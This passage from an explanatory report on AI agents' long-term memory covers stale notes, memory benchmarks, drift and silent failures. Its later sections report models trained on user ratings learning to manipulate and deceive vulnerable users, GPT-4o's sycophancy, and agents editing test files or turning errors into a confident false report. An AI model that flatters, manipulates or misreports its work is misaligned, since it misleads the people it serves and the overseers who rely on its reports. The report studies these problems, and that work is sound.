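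Patel then made the conversations 24 times longer, from about 2 sessions to about 48. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on 25 questions fell from 68% to 28%. Giving it 24 times as much space for notes, about 7,150 characters, left the score at 28%. The extra space changed the wording of all 25 answers, but four wrong answers became right and four right answers became wrong.

The test had so few questions that it could have missed a moderate benefit from the larger notes. The added sessions were unrelated to the changed fact, so the experiment measured how well the model preserves one update among a lot of other material. The 92% score for full context comes from the short conversations, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could read 48 sessions equally well.

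Training helped only a little. Patel used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 invented conversations, rewarding it for giving the current value. Its score on the 78 real questions rose from 7 correct answers (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This result comes from a single training run.

OpenAI says it developed its 2026 version of dreaming partly to tackle outdated memories. On the company's own test of updating outdated information, which Patel cites, ChatGPT succeeded 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024.

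### Changes that nobody states

Ana named both suppliers in her message, but many changes are only implied. Suppose the requests agent has a note that she goes to a gym next to her flat before work. In August, she asks it to help her set up electricity and broadband in a flat in another city. She never mentions the gym, but the note is probably out of date.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a benchmark from 400 implied changes. Half concern a single fact, such as a user who lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of someone's life affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers placed each pair of conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three kinds of question, which for Ana might be:

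- **Direct:** "Does Ana still go to the gym next to her old flat?"
- **False assumption:** "Since Ana goes to that gym every morning, where nearby could she have breakfast?"
- **Open-ended:** "Plan Ana's mornings for next week."

The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the systems answered correctly:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | Zep | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
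| Same fact: direct | 92.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 91.0 |
| Same fact: false assumption | 30.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Same fact: open-ended | 71.0 | 29.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 32.0 |
| Knock-on: direct | 69.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| Knock-on: false assumption | 14.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 75.0 |
| Knock-on: open-ended | 55.0 | 17.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 15.7 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 68.0 |

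Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, usually recognised a change in a single fact when asked about it directly. It did much worse when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true, as people's requests often are. A colleague of Ana's who writes "Get some more paper from Harlow" makes the same kind of assumption.

The memory systems all ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% by itself, so their low scores partly reflect the model. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user has left Portland, but they could be on holiday.

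Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, which scored highest of the existing memory systems at 17.8%. When new information arrived, LightMem found the matching old entry 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. For direct questions, its search ranked the old entry first 88.2% of the time. The new entry was in the top 20 results 77.5% of the time, but the model still answered more than half of those questions wrong. LightMem therefore had three of the four faults in the table about Harlow.

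Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, does more processing when it saves memories. After each new session, a model searches for old entries that the new information might affect, including entries about other parts of the user's life. It decides whether to keep, retire or replace each one, or mark the current situation as unknown. If the user moved, for example, the model would reconsider the entry about their gym. This made CUPMem good at rejecting false assumptions, but it was still weak on open-ended requests.

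The system in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) checks a draft answer before the user sees it. A plan that has Ana leaving home at 8.30 depends on her old address without mentioning it, so checking only the plan's statements would miss the problem. When GPT-5.5 checked only the statements in drafts, it caught 38% of the stale assumptions behind open-ended answers. The system also lists what has changed in the user's life and tests the draft against each change.

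With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, this raised accuracy on STALE from 39.5% to 73.6%. In separate tests where nothing relevant had changed, the system rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version that only repaired errors rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE, so it seems a much better choice for a busy office.

### When the model has both notes

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often similarity search ranks an old fact above the current one. It used 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. On the 468 held back for testing, the search ranked an out-of-date version first 53% of the time.

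A model can still give an outdated answer when it retrieves both the old fact and the new one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that later ones replaced earlier ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly when the current fact appeared with three unrelated statements. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated fact.

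The updates in this test contradicted common knowledge. One changed the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. The old answer probably appeared many times in the model's training data, which would make it harder to replace. Facts about Ana's paper supplier were not repeated in training, so the effect may be smaller in her office.

### Worse than no memory

In PAHF's household tests, the agent that could only ask questions did worse with stale notes than an agent with no memory.

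Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, found a similar effect with a program that had to choose the right tool for each job. It worked through 160 tasks in four phases. In the third, a hidden setting changed so that tools that had worked before now failed. The researchers ran the test 50 times for each kind of memory:

| Memory | Success rate during the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
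| Keeps everything (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Replaces an entry with the latest success | 0.210 |
| Clears its memory after failures | 0.796 |
| Retires contradicted entries (TEPA) | 0.950 |

Without a memory, the program chose the right tool about 31% of the time. With old entries in memory, it kept returning to tools that used to work. Replacing entries with newer successes didn't help, because the program rarely had a new success to save while following an old entry.

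Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when this happens. Let *s* be the chance that the search returns a stale entry, *h* the chance that the agent follows it, and *b* the benefit the agent gets from entries that are still true. Memory is worse than none when

*s* × *h* > *b*

For example, if the search returns a stale note for 60% of tasks and the agent follows it 80% of the time, stale notes spoil 48% of tasks. If the good notes raise the success rate by only 20 points, the agent would do better with an empty memory.

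TEPA files each entry under a subject, such as "paper supplier", and counts its successes and failures. It estimates the entry's reliability as

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

and retires the entry if this falls below 0.3. By itself, that rule would be very slow. An entry with ten successes starts at 11/12, or 0.92, and would need 25 failures in a row to fall below 0.3. TEPA therefore also retires an entry when its recent success rate drops below 34%, once it has at least three results. Retired entries go into an archive that people can check but ordinary searches skip.

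The reversal is highly artificial. A fixed program, not a language model, made the choices, and it received immediate feedback and ready-made subject labels. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, TEPA's score fell to 0.777. A repeat with real files gave nearly the same results, but it used the same schedule of changes and rules for updating memory.

Other tests by Zhou and colleagues suggest that TEPA has more modest benefits. On a stream of changing user preferences, a version of TEPA scored 0.910 overall, no better than having no memory. It prevented the harm from old preferences but did not otherwise help. In another test, a language model answered simple questions about changed facts. TEPA and a memory that kept only the newest value both scored 0.890, while a memory that kept everything scored 0.583. If users state their changes as clearly as Ana did, replacing the old value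 may be enough.

Stale experience can also be less harmful than in the reversal test. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared agents that kept their experience in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script. In all four forms, stale experience lost much but not all of its benefit.

### Dates and replacements

The cheapest remedy is to store a date with each note. Murshed compared two ways of using dates with replacing the old version outright. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which answered from the five best matches:

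| Method | Current version ranked first | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Newest of the two best matches goes first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| New version overwrites the old one | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Putting the newest match first doubled the search score but made the answers worse, because the old versions were still in the context window. Reversing the order of the same notes improved the answers instead, so this model was evidently sensitive to their position. A second model improved slightly with the newest match first. Showing the year beside each fact solved most of the problem for both models and added almost no overhead.

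A wrong date can mislead a model, though. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small models a current calendar entry and a stale note about which room to book. Qwen3-8B ignored a plain stale note every time. Dating the note later than the calendar entry made the model follow it 56 percentage points more often, averaged over several versions of the prompt. An overnight rewrite could cause this in Ana's office if it put July's date on the January note about Harlow. The system should keep the original message's date through every rewrite.

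Validity periods avoid this confusion by recording when a fact stopped being true, but only if the search uses them. Zep's graph records these periods. Murshed tested Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, on 150 facts. Graphiti correctly added end dates to 157 of 179 outdated entries, but its default search ignored those dates and ranked the current version first only 34.7% of the time. Ranking valid entries ahead of outdated ones raised that rate to 83.3%.

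A supersession link keeps the old note and connects it to the one that replaced it. To add the link, the system must first recognise that both notes concern the same thing. In StaleBench, exact name matching ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as a surname. Looser name matching, applied to both the stored facts and the question, raised this to 83.1%. "Ana has switched to Brightwell" would be harder still to match, because it names neither Harlow nor paper.

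Linking is safer than deleting if the system makes a mistake. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model edits or deletes old facts as new ones arrive. With the smaller of two models, the search results contained no version of 13.3% of the facts tested. Old records of failure can also be useful. In *AMBER* (2026), web agents that overwrote their memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to it.

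Sometimes nobody knows which note is newer or more reliable. Suppose two employees give different entrances for Brightwell's deliveries. Keeping the latest report would be right only by chance. *MoM* (2026) records both as disputed until later evidence settles which is right. In a test with 140 such conflicts, this gave the right answer 97.9% of the time once that evidence had settled them, compared with 57.1% for a store that simply kept all the reports.

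### Going back to the source

An agent can also check a note just before acting on it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a programming agent whose memories cite the lines of code that support them. GitHub chose to verify those lines when the agent needs the memory because cleaning up the whole store in the background would have been complex and expensive.

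This suits code because the cited lines show how the program works now. Rereading Ana's message of 3 June would not reveal a later change. The purchasing agent would need to check a source that people keep current, such as an approved supplier list, or ask Ana. Asking her before buying each box of paper would annoy her, but asking before signing a year's contract would be sensible.

### Why age is a poor guide

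Some systems delete notes after a fixed time or gradually lower their ranking. Suppose the requests agent saved two notes:

- In January: "Ben is allergic to peanuts."
- At 9 a.m. today: "Brightwell's sales representative is coming at 3 p.m."

At noon, the representative moves the visit to 4 p.m., and the agent fails to connect the new time with the old note. A rule that deletes every note after 30 days keeps the wrong meeting time, but it deleted the note about the allergy months ago. If someone orders lunch for the visit, the allergy is the fact that matters most, and the agent no longer has it. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Memory Needs a Garbage Collector* (2026) objects to fixed expiry for the same reason, although it accepts a time limit as a backstop.

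Gradual decay has the same weakness. If a note's weight halves every 30 days, the allergy note keeps 1/64 of its weight after 180 days, while the three-hour-old meeting time has lost almost none. In StaleBench, a search that favoured recent facts through gradual decay ranked the current version first 78.4% of the time, which beat plain similarity but not the other methods in the table. Every fact in that test had changed, so the test did not measure whether a method ranks old facts too low when they are still true.

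*FadeMem* (2026) combines decay with a check for contradictions. When a new note contradicts an old one, the system multiplies the old note's strength by

e^(−*ρ* × *d*)

Here *ρ* (rho) sets how strong the effect is, and *d* is the age gap between the notes divided by a fixed period, capped at 1. With *ρ* = 1 and a period of 30 days, the January note about Harlow would keep 37% of its strength after Ana's June message. But the 3 p.m. meeting note would keep 99.6%, because the correction came only three hours later. The formula gives the least effect to quick corrections, which are often the clearest sign that a note is wrong.

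Expiry can also depend on use. GitHub deletes Copilot's stored facts and preferences after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart when the agent checks an entry and uses it. Losing a fact about code does little harm because the agent can usually find it again in the code. But the record of Ben's allergy, like the record of the December calendars, could easily go unused for 28 days, and the agent would have nowhere else to look up the allergy.

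Expiry works better when it depends on the kind of fact. The meeting note can expire when the meeting ends, but if the meeting is rescheduled before then, the new time should replace the old one. The allergy note should stay, however old it gets, until Ben or someone else with reliable information changes it.

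## How does an agent's reliability change over months of use?

Suppose Ana tests the purchasing agent in January with twenty orders, and it gets nineteen right. By December, its memory holds hundreds of notes, many of them similar, and some of the facts they record have changed more than once. The vendor may also have replaced the model that writes the notes. A test on the first day can't show how reliable the agent will be under these conditions, because its memory is still almost empty.

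### Asking the same questions again

One way to measure changes in reliability is to ask an agent the same questions repeatedly as its memory grows. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) does this with the AgingBench benchmark. The benchmark's software generates a long series of conversations between a user and an assistant in one of six settings: research, daily life, project decisions, software planning, a personal notebook, or a mix of travel, shopping and email.

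The facts the agent must remember, such as the user's library membership number, appear in the first eight sessions. Later sessions include similar facts about other people, such as an uncle's membership number. Some of the user's circumstances also change.

The main tests run for 50 sessions and include ten rounds of questions between sessions 8 and 50, with answers graded by fixed rules. Some additional tests run for 200 sessions. At one session per working day, 50 sessions would take ten weeks and 200 would take forty, but the tests run them back to back.

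Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems, including A-Mem and Mem0, and compared them with an agent that could read the whole history. These four arrangements had very different results:

- **Whole history:** the model reads every conversation so far.
- **Plain search:** the system stores every exchange word for word and searches by meaning.
- **Notebook:** after each session, the model adds, rewrites or deletes short notes. It reads the whole notebook when it answers.
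- **Rolling summary:** the system keeps the latest session in full, and the model folds older ones into a summary with a word limit.

The table shows the percentage of the original facts that the agent got right at session 8 and then at session 50:

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 93 → 8 | 100 → 94 | 97 → 97 |
| Plain search | 95 → 58 | 99 → 62 | 98 → 69 |
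| Notebook | 48 → 19 | 90 → 87 | 97 → 92 |
| Rolling summary | 52 → 7 | 49 → 2 | 91 → 8 |

An early test would have favoured the type of memory that did worse later. With GPT-6 Luna, plain search scored 99% at session 8 and the notebook scored 90%, but by session 50 search had fallen to 62% and the notebook to 87%. An early test would also have shown only a small part of the difference between the models. When both could read the whole history, GPT-4o-mini began 7 points behind GPT-6 Luna and finished 86 points behind.

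### Four kinds of loss

AgingBench measures four ways in which a memory can become less reliable:

- **Compression** is the share of the original facts that are no longer in memory at the end. Ana's reason for leaving Harlow could disappear this way.
- **Interference** is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory. The agent might confuse Brightwell's payment terms with those of another supplier.
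- **Revision** is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an old version, such as naming Harlow in July.
- **Maintenance** is the extra share of stored facts that disappear after someone changes the system, compared with an identical run without the change. In the main tests, a different model took over writing the memory at session 30.

These are the losses for five of the systems with GPT-6 Luna, in percentage points, so lower is better:

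| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| Notebook | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Rolling summary | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |

No system was best on all four. MemoryOS, which sorts conversations into pages, topic summaries and a user profile, kept every original fact but usually gave an old version of facts that had changed. The rolling summary rarely gave an old version, but it lost nearly all the original facts.

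An agent that says it doesn't know the answer isn't penalized in the revision column, so forgetting a fact completely can improve its score there. The interference figure for the rolling summary covers only the few facts the summary retained.

SimpleMem, which extracts short entries from conversations, came close to the best score on every measure. With Claude Haiku 5.5, SimpleMem and the notebook each lost at most 6 points in all four columns. Large losses over 50 sessions are therefore common but avoidable.

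### What a stronger model can fix

A stronger model helps only with the steps it carries out. With plain search, the model just reads what the search returns, so it can't use a fact that the search missed. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna therefore raised final accuracy only from 58% to 62%. With the notebook, the model also writes the memory, and the same replacement raised final accuracy from 19% to 87%.

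An agent can still perform poorly when a good model writes its memory. All three models in the first table finished below 10% with the rolling summary, which could be only about 2% as long as the conversations it replaced.

A newer model can even damage a memory it takes over from an older one. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a rolling summary from Claude Haiku 4.5, the memory lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than when the older model stayed. The vendor of Ana's agents could cause a similar loss with a routine upgrade, and testing the new model with an empty memory would not reveal it.

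Some losses are sudden. In one timeline, GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update and left five. Averaging across timelines can make a sudden loss look like a gradual decline.

Agents find it especially difficult to work out facts from a series of changes. In tests with 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna read the whole history and answered questions about things that had changed several times. When a fact had 6 versions, the model named the current one 94% of the time and counted the versions correctly 92% of the time. With 30 versions, it named the current one 83% of the time but counted the versions correctly only 6% of the time.

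If Ana wants to know how often the office has changed suppliers, it would be safer for the software to keep a running count.

### Failed answers that look complete

People usually ask an agent to do something, and the request may depend on a fact they don't mention. For example, Ana is more likely to write "Draft an email asking our paper supplier to deliver on Friday" than to ask "Who supplies our printer paper?"

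When Zhu and colleagues reworded their questions as requests of this kind, accuracy fell across the memory systems and settings they tested. Systems that search their memories had particular trouble finding the right entry, because the request gave them less to search for. Systems that load the whole memory gave the model the fact more often, but the model failed to use it when writing the draft.

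Most of the failed replies were fluent drafts that looked complete but used the wrong name, left the name out or contained a placeholder. The agent asked the user for the missing fact only in a minority of cases. Ana would notice an email that began "Dear [supplier]", but she might well approve one addressed to Harlow.

Similarly, on the direct questions, the agent with plain search and GPT-4o-mini rarely said that it didn't know and increasingly gave a fact about someone else. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the agent to reply with only a name or number.

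### Finding the step that failed

If the bookkeeping agent gets only half its answers right, someone has to find out whether to repair its search, its notes or its model. AgingBench does this by asking the same questions under three conditions. Here they are with invented scores:

| Condition | What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Whatever the agent's own search returns | 50% |
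| Perfect retrieval | All the stored entries that bear on the question | 75% |
| Perfect context | The original messages that bear on the question | 95% |

The differences between the scores give three losses:

- retrieval loss = 75 − 50 = 25 points
- writing loss = 95 − 75 = 20 points
- reasoning loss = 100 − 95 = 5 points

The agent lost 50 points, and better search could recover up to 25 of them. The next 20 require better notes, because the original messages contained the answer but the stored entries did not. The last 5 come from questions that the model got wrong even when given the right messages.

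In both perfect conditions, the model also receives competing facts, such as a former supplier's name, and must identify the correct one.

In one real case, seven memory systems were asked which bank a user's budgeting app connects to, and six gave the same wrong answer, a bank connected to someone else's app. Three of the six answered correctly with perfect retrieval. The other three needed the original messages because their memories had lost the link between the user's app and its bank.

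The results can guide repairs but do not measure causes exactly. They probably understate the reasoning loss, because relevant messages are easier to use on their own. At session 50, an agent using Mem0 failed 2% of questions when it received only the relevant messages and 20% when those messages were mixed with its own search results.

The conversations are also synthetic, and the planted facts are unusually easy to score. Zhu and colleagues call for checks against records from deployed agents.

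### Forty tasks without a reset

AgingBench tests what an agent keeps from one session to the next, but an agent can also change within a single long session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a row without clearing the conversation or the agents' own files, and compared the results with those from starting fresh on each task.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. In GAIA2, an assistant works with the email, calendar and contacts on a simulated phone. In SWE-Bench Pro, a programming agent fixes problems in real software projects. The tasks did not depend on one another, so carrying over earlier work could help or hinder the agent.

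Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did almost as well as with fresh starts, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. The averages hide a loss of consistency, however. These are the results on SWE-Bench Pro, where each agent attempted every task three times:

| Model | Average success, fresh start | Average success, no reset | Solved all three times, fresh start | Solved all three times, no reset |
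|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

An agent's average accuracy can stay the same while its consistency falls. Suppose it gets every paper order right and every toner order wrong. Its average is 50%, and Ana can safely leave the paper orders to it. If it later gets two in three paper orders right and one in three toner orders, its average is still 50%, but she has to check every order.

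The agents also wrote 20% to 60% less text per task. On GAIA2, this reduction began with the second task, long before the context window was full. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents read fewer files before making changes. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost almost no average accuracy by doing this, apparently because they already knew the code. DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad changes early and edited existing test files about ten times as often as it did with fresh starts.

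Some agents saved scripts with hidden assumptions. One agent saved a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130, then reused it on later tasks. Over 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that stopped at a fixed number and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. A script like this could work in Ana's office for a year, then fail without an error message when the office added its 131st supplier.

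On SWE-Bench Pro, extending the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens made all three models less accurate. With the larger window, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower than it did with fresh starts.

Training helped more. A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, solved 45.8% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks when it started each one fresh, but only 25.6% without resets. Froger and colleagues trained it on phone-assistant tasks that came in groups of six after a long history of earlier work. Its SWE-Bench Pro score without resets rose to 42.0%, even though the training included no programming tasks. When it was trained on isolated tasks instead, it scored 24.4%.

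Most of that improvement came from training with a long history. An agent trained on one task at a time after the same kind of history reached 41.3%. Grouping the tasks mainly made the agent more efficient.

These results do not show a steady decline with use. For the three larger models on GAIA2, Froger and colleagues found no clear relationship between a task's place in the sequence and the change in performance.

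### Tasks that depend on earlier ones

Remembering a fact is only useful if the agent acts on it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use what they remember, with 701 tasks that are each divided into 2 to 16 sessions. For example, an agent might buy a camera in one session and have to choose a lens that fits it in a later one. The other tasks involve planning group trips, searching the web, and working through proofs in mathematics and physics.

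The 13 arrangements tested solved between 9% and 20% of tasks, averaged over the subjects. With the same small GPT model answering, the agent solved 16% with its whole history in the context window, 12% to 14% with each of five dedicated memory systems, and 20% when it searched past records by meaning. Success also fell at later steps in every arrangement.

That fall is not a direct measure of how a memory ages. If the agent buys the wrong camera, choosing the right lens becomes harder even if it remembers the camera perfectly. AgingBench avoids this problem by repeating the same questions, although most of its questions require no action. The three benchmarks therefore complement one another:

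| | Zhu and colleagues | Froger and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 200 sessions | Up to 40 tasks in one session | 2 to 16 sessions |
| What the agent does | Mostly answers questions about earlier facts | Completes separate tasks | Completes tasks that build on earlier ones |
| Main comparison | The same questions earlier on | The same tasks with a fresh start | Different kinds of memory |

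Some of the MemoryArena tasks are too hard to reveal differences between memory systems. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel planning tasks with a small model, Qwen3-8B, every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit.

Other work on "long-horizon" agents covers much shorter periods. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs with nine models and reports that success on a task with tools fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero within sixteen steps. An office agent could take sixteen steps in one morning, so this is evidence about long tasks, not months of use.

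### Agent Drift and its stability index

Behavioural drift usually means any gradual change in what an agent does that nobody intended. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, divides such changes into three types and uses "behavioural" more narrowly:

- **Semantic drift:** the agent's work moves away from what the user asked for. For example, a financial agent's reports might gradually shift from risks to opportunities.
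- **Coordination drift:** a team of agents works together less well. The agent that assigns work might overload some agents and neglect others.
- **Behavioural drift:** an agent adopts a new way of working, such as keeping results in the conversation when it should use its memory tool.

Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures in four groups:

index = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

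*C* is the consistency of the agent's responses, *T* is the stability of its tool use, *I* is how well the agents coordinate, and *B* covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people intervene. Each is the average of three measures that run from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The system reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

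The index can count successful learning as drift. One of the three measures in *T* compares the values an agent enters in its tools with those it used to enter. When Ana switches to Brightwell for paper, the agent enters a new supplier name on every paper order. If that measure fell from 1 to 0.1, *T* would fall by 0.3 and the index by 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, even though the agent was doing what she asked.

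Rath simulated 847 workflows rather than observing working agents, and also generated the labels for correct and incorrect work. In these simulations, Rath reports that drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and raised human interventions from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions.

The paper's methods section makes clear that the months are simulated too. Its limitations section could give a different impression because it refers to financial services data and observation windows of up to 18 months.

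The figures therefore show what happens under the simulation's assumptions, and Ana can't use them to estimate how likely her agents are to drift or how soon. The comparison is also partly circular. Human interventions lower the index, so systems with a low index will tend to have more of them.

AgingBench also uses invented conversations, but it runs them through real models and memory software, so the errors it reports are ones those systems made. The categories in *Agent Drift* are more useful than its numbers because they suggest what an office could monitor.

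Monitoring an agent for drift requires a baseline for its ordinary variation. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes running the same agent several times before replacing its model. A difference after the replacement counts as drift only if it is larger than the differences between those runs.

### Eight weeks with a working assistant

Measurements from real deployments are much rarer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal assistant that Wu built and has run since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and more than 1,100 notes. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents containing at least 28 silent failures, in which no usable warning reached a person.

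The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of them. In most cases, more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing.

Several incidents involved stored information. In one, the software saved error messages instead of findings from the notes, and a language model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report was false but looked like the assistant's usual work, much like the failed drafts in AgingBench.

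In another incident, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file it mistook for a notes file. The software reserved that file for a special routine, which made the model answer every message with a short code. The messaging system deleted the code, so the user received no replies for 13 hours.

Many of the other causes had little to do with memory. The 60-day failure was a backup that the computer's operating system had blocked.

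New forms of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, even as Wu added safeguards. This suggests that the system didn't steadily become less reliable but hadn't become reliable either, though the software was changing throughout. The study covers only one system, and Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers. It also includes only silent failures that someone eventually found, so it can't show what share of tasks went wrong.

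None of these studies tracks how accurately a real agent does the same work over many months.

### Repeating the test at work

Ana's company could collect some of this evidence itself. It could write a fixed set of questions and requests with known answers, then run them every month on a copy of the agents' memory, so the test doesn't add anything to the original. It should also run them before and after the vendor changes the model.

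Twenty orders would be too few to measure a small drop in reliability. An agent that is right 95% of the time will get 17 or fewer of 20 orders right in about one test in thirteen, so a drop from 19 to 17 could easily be chance. More orders, with several attempts at each, would give a clearer result and show whether the agent had become less consistent.

Someone also has to keep the test's answers up to date. If the test still lists Harlow as the paper supplier after 3 June, the purchasing agent will lose marks for correctly ordering from Brightwell.

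## Can adapting to users make an agent less honest or less safe?

In November, Brightwell offers Ana a discount if she signs a three-year contract, and she tells the requests agent it's a great idea. If the agent agreed, she would probably give the reply a thumbs-up. It could instead point out that she has used Brightwell for only five months, about as long as she used Harlow before leaving. That reply might annoy her at first, but she might be glad of it a year later.

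Her rating covers only what she approves of now. It leaves out what will serve her later and the interests of everyone else, such as the company that has to pay for the contract. An agent that learns from ratings can therefore get better scores while giving worse advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls this sycophancy, in which the model pursues approval, often through flattery or agreement, without improving the answer.

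An agent can become sycophantic through training if developers reward the replies that users like. It can also become sycophantic without any change to its weights if it saves a user's opinion in memory and later defers to that opinion.

### Training on approval

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that the models learned to manipulate and deceive these users to get better ratings, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily have hidden the problem.

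A milder version of the problem reached real users the following April, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked helpful by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

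A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the training program scores each reply for quality and for approval, and gives approval a weight *a*:

reward = (1 − *a*) × quality + *a* × approval

Suppose a candid reply about Ana's contract scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *a* is 0.4, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.72. If *a* is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. A modest change in the weight reverses which reply the training favours. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its own.)

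OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. But that trial relied on measures such as ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

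The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended and had changed its standing instructions. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

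### Advice with and without a profile

OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 US students who had used a chatbot for two weeks. They condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice on ten personal disputes, with and without the profile.

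The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint of this. The table shows how often that happened without any information about the user, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model received some:

| Model | No information | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
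|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

None of the disputes was the student's own, so the profiles gave the models little reason to change their verdicts. For three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with a prompt to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.1's result suggests that a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable.

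The students also rated explanations of political topics from two of the models. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately from the conversations.

### When an opinion becomes a note

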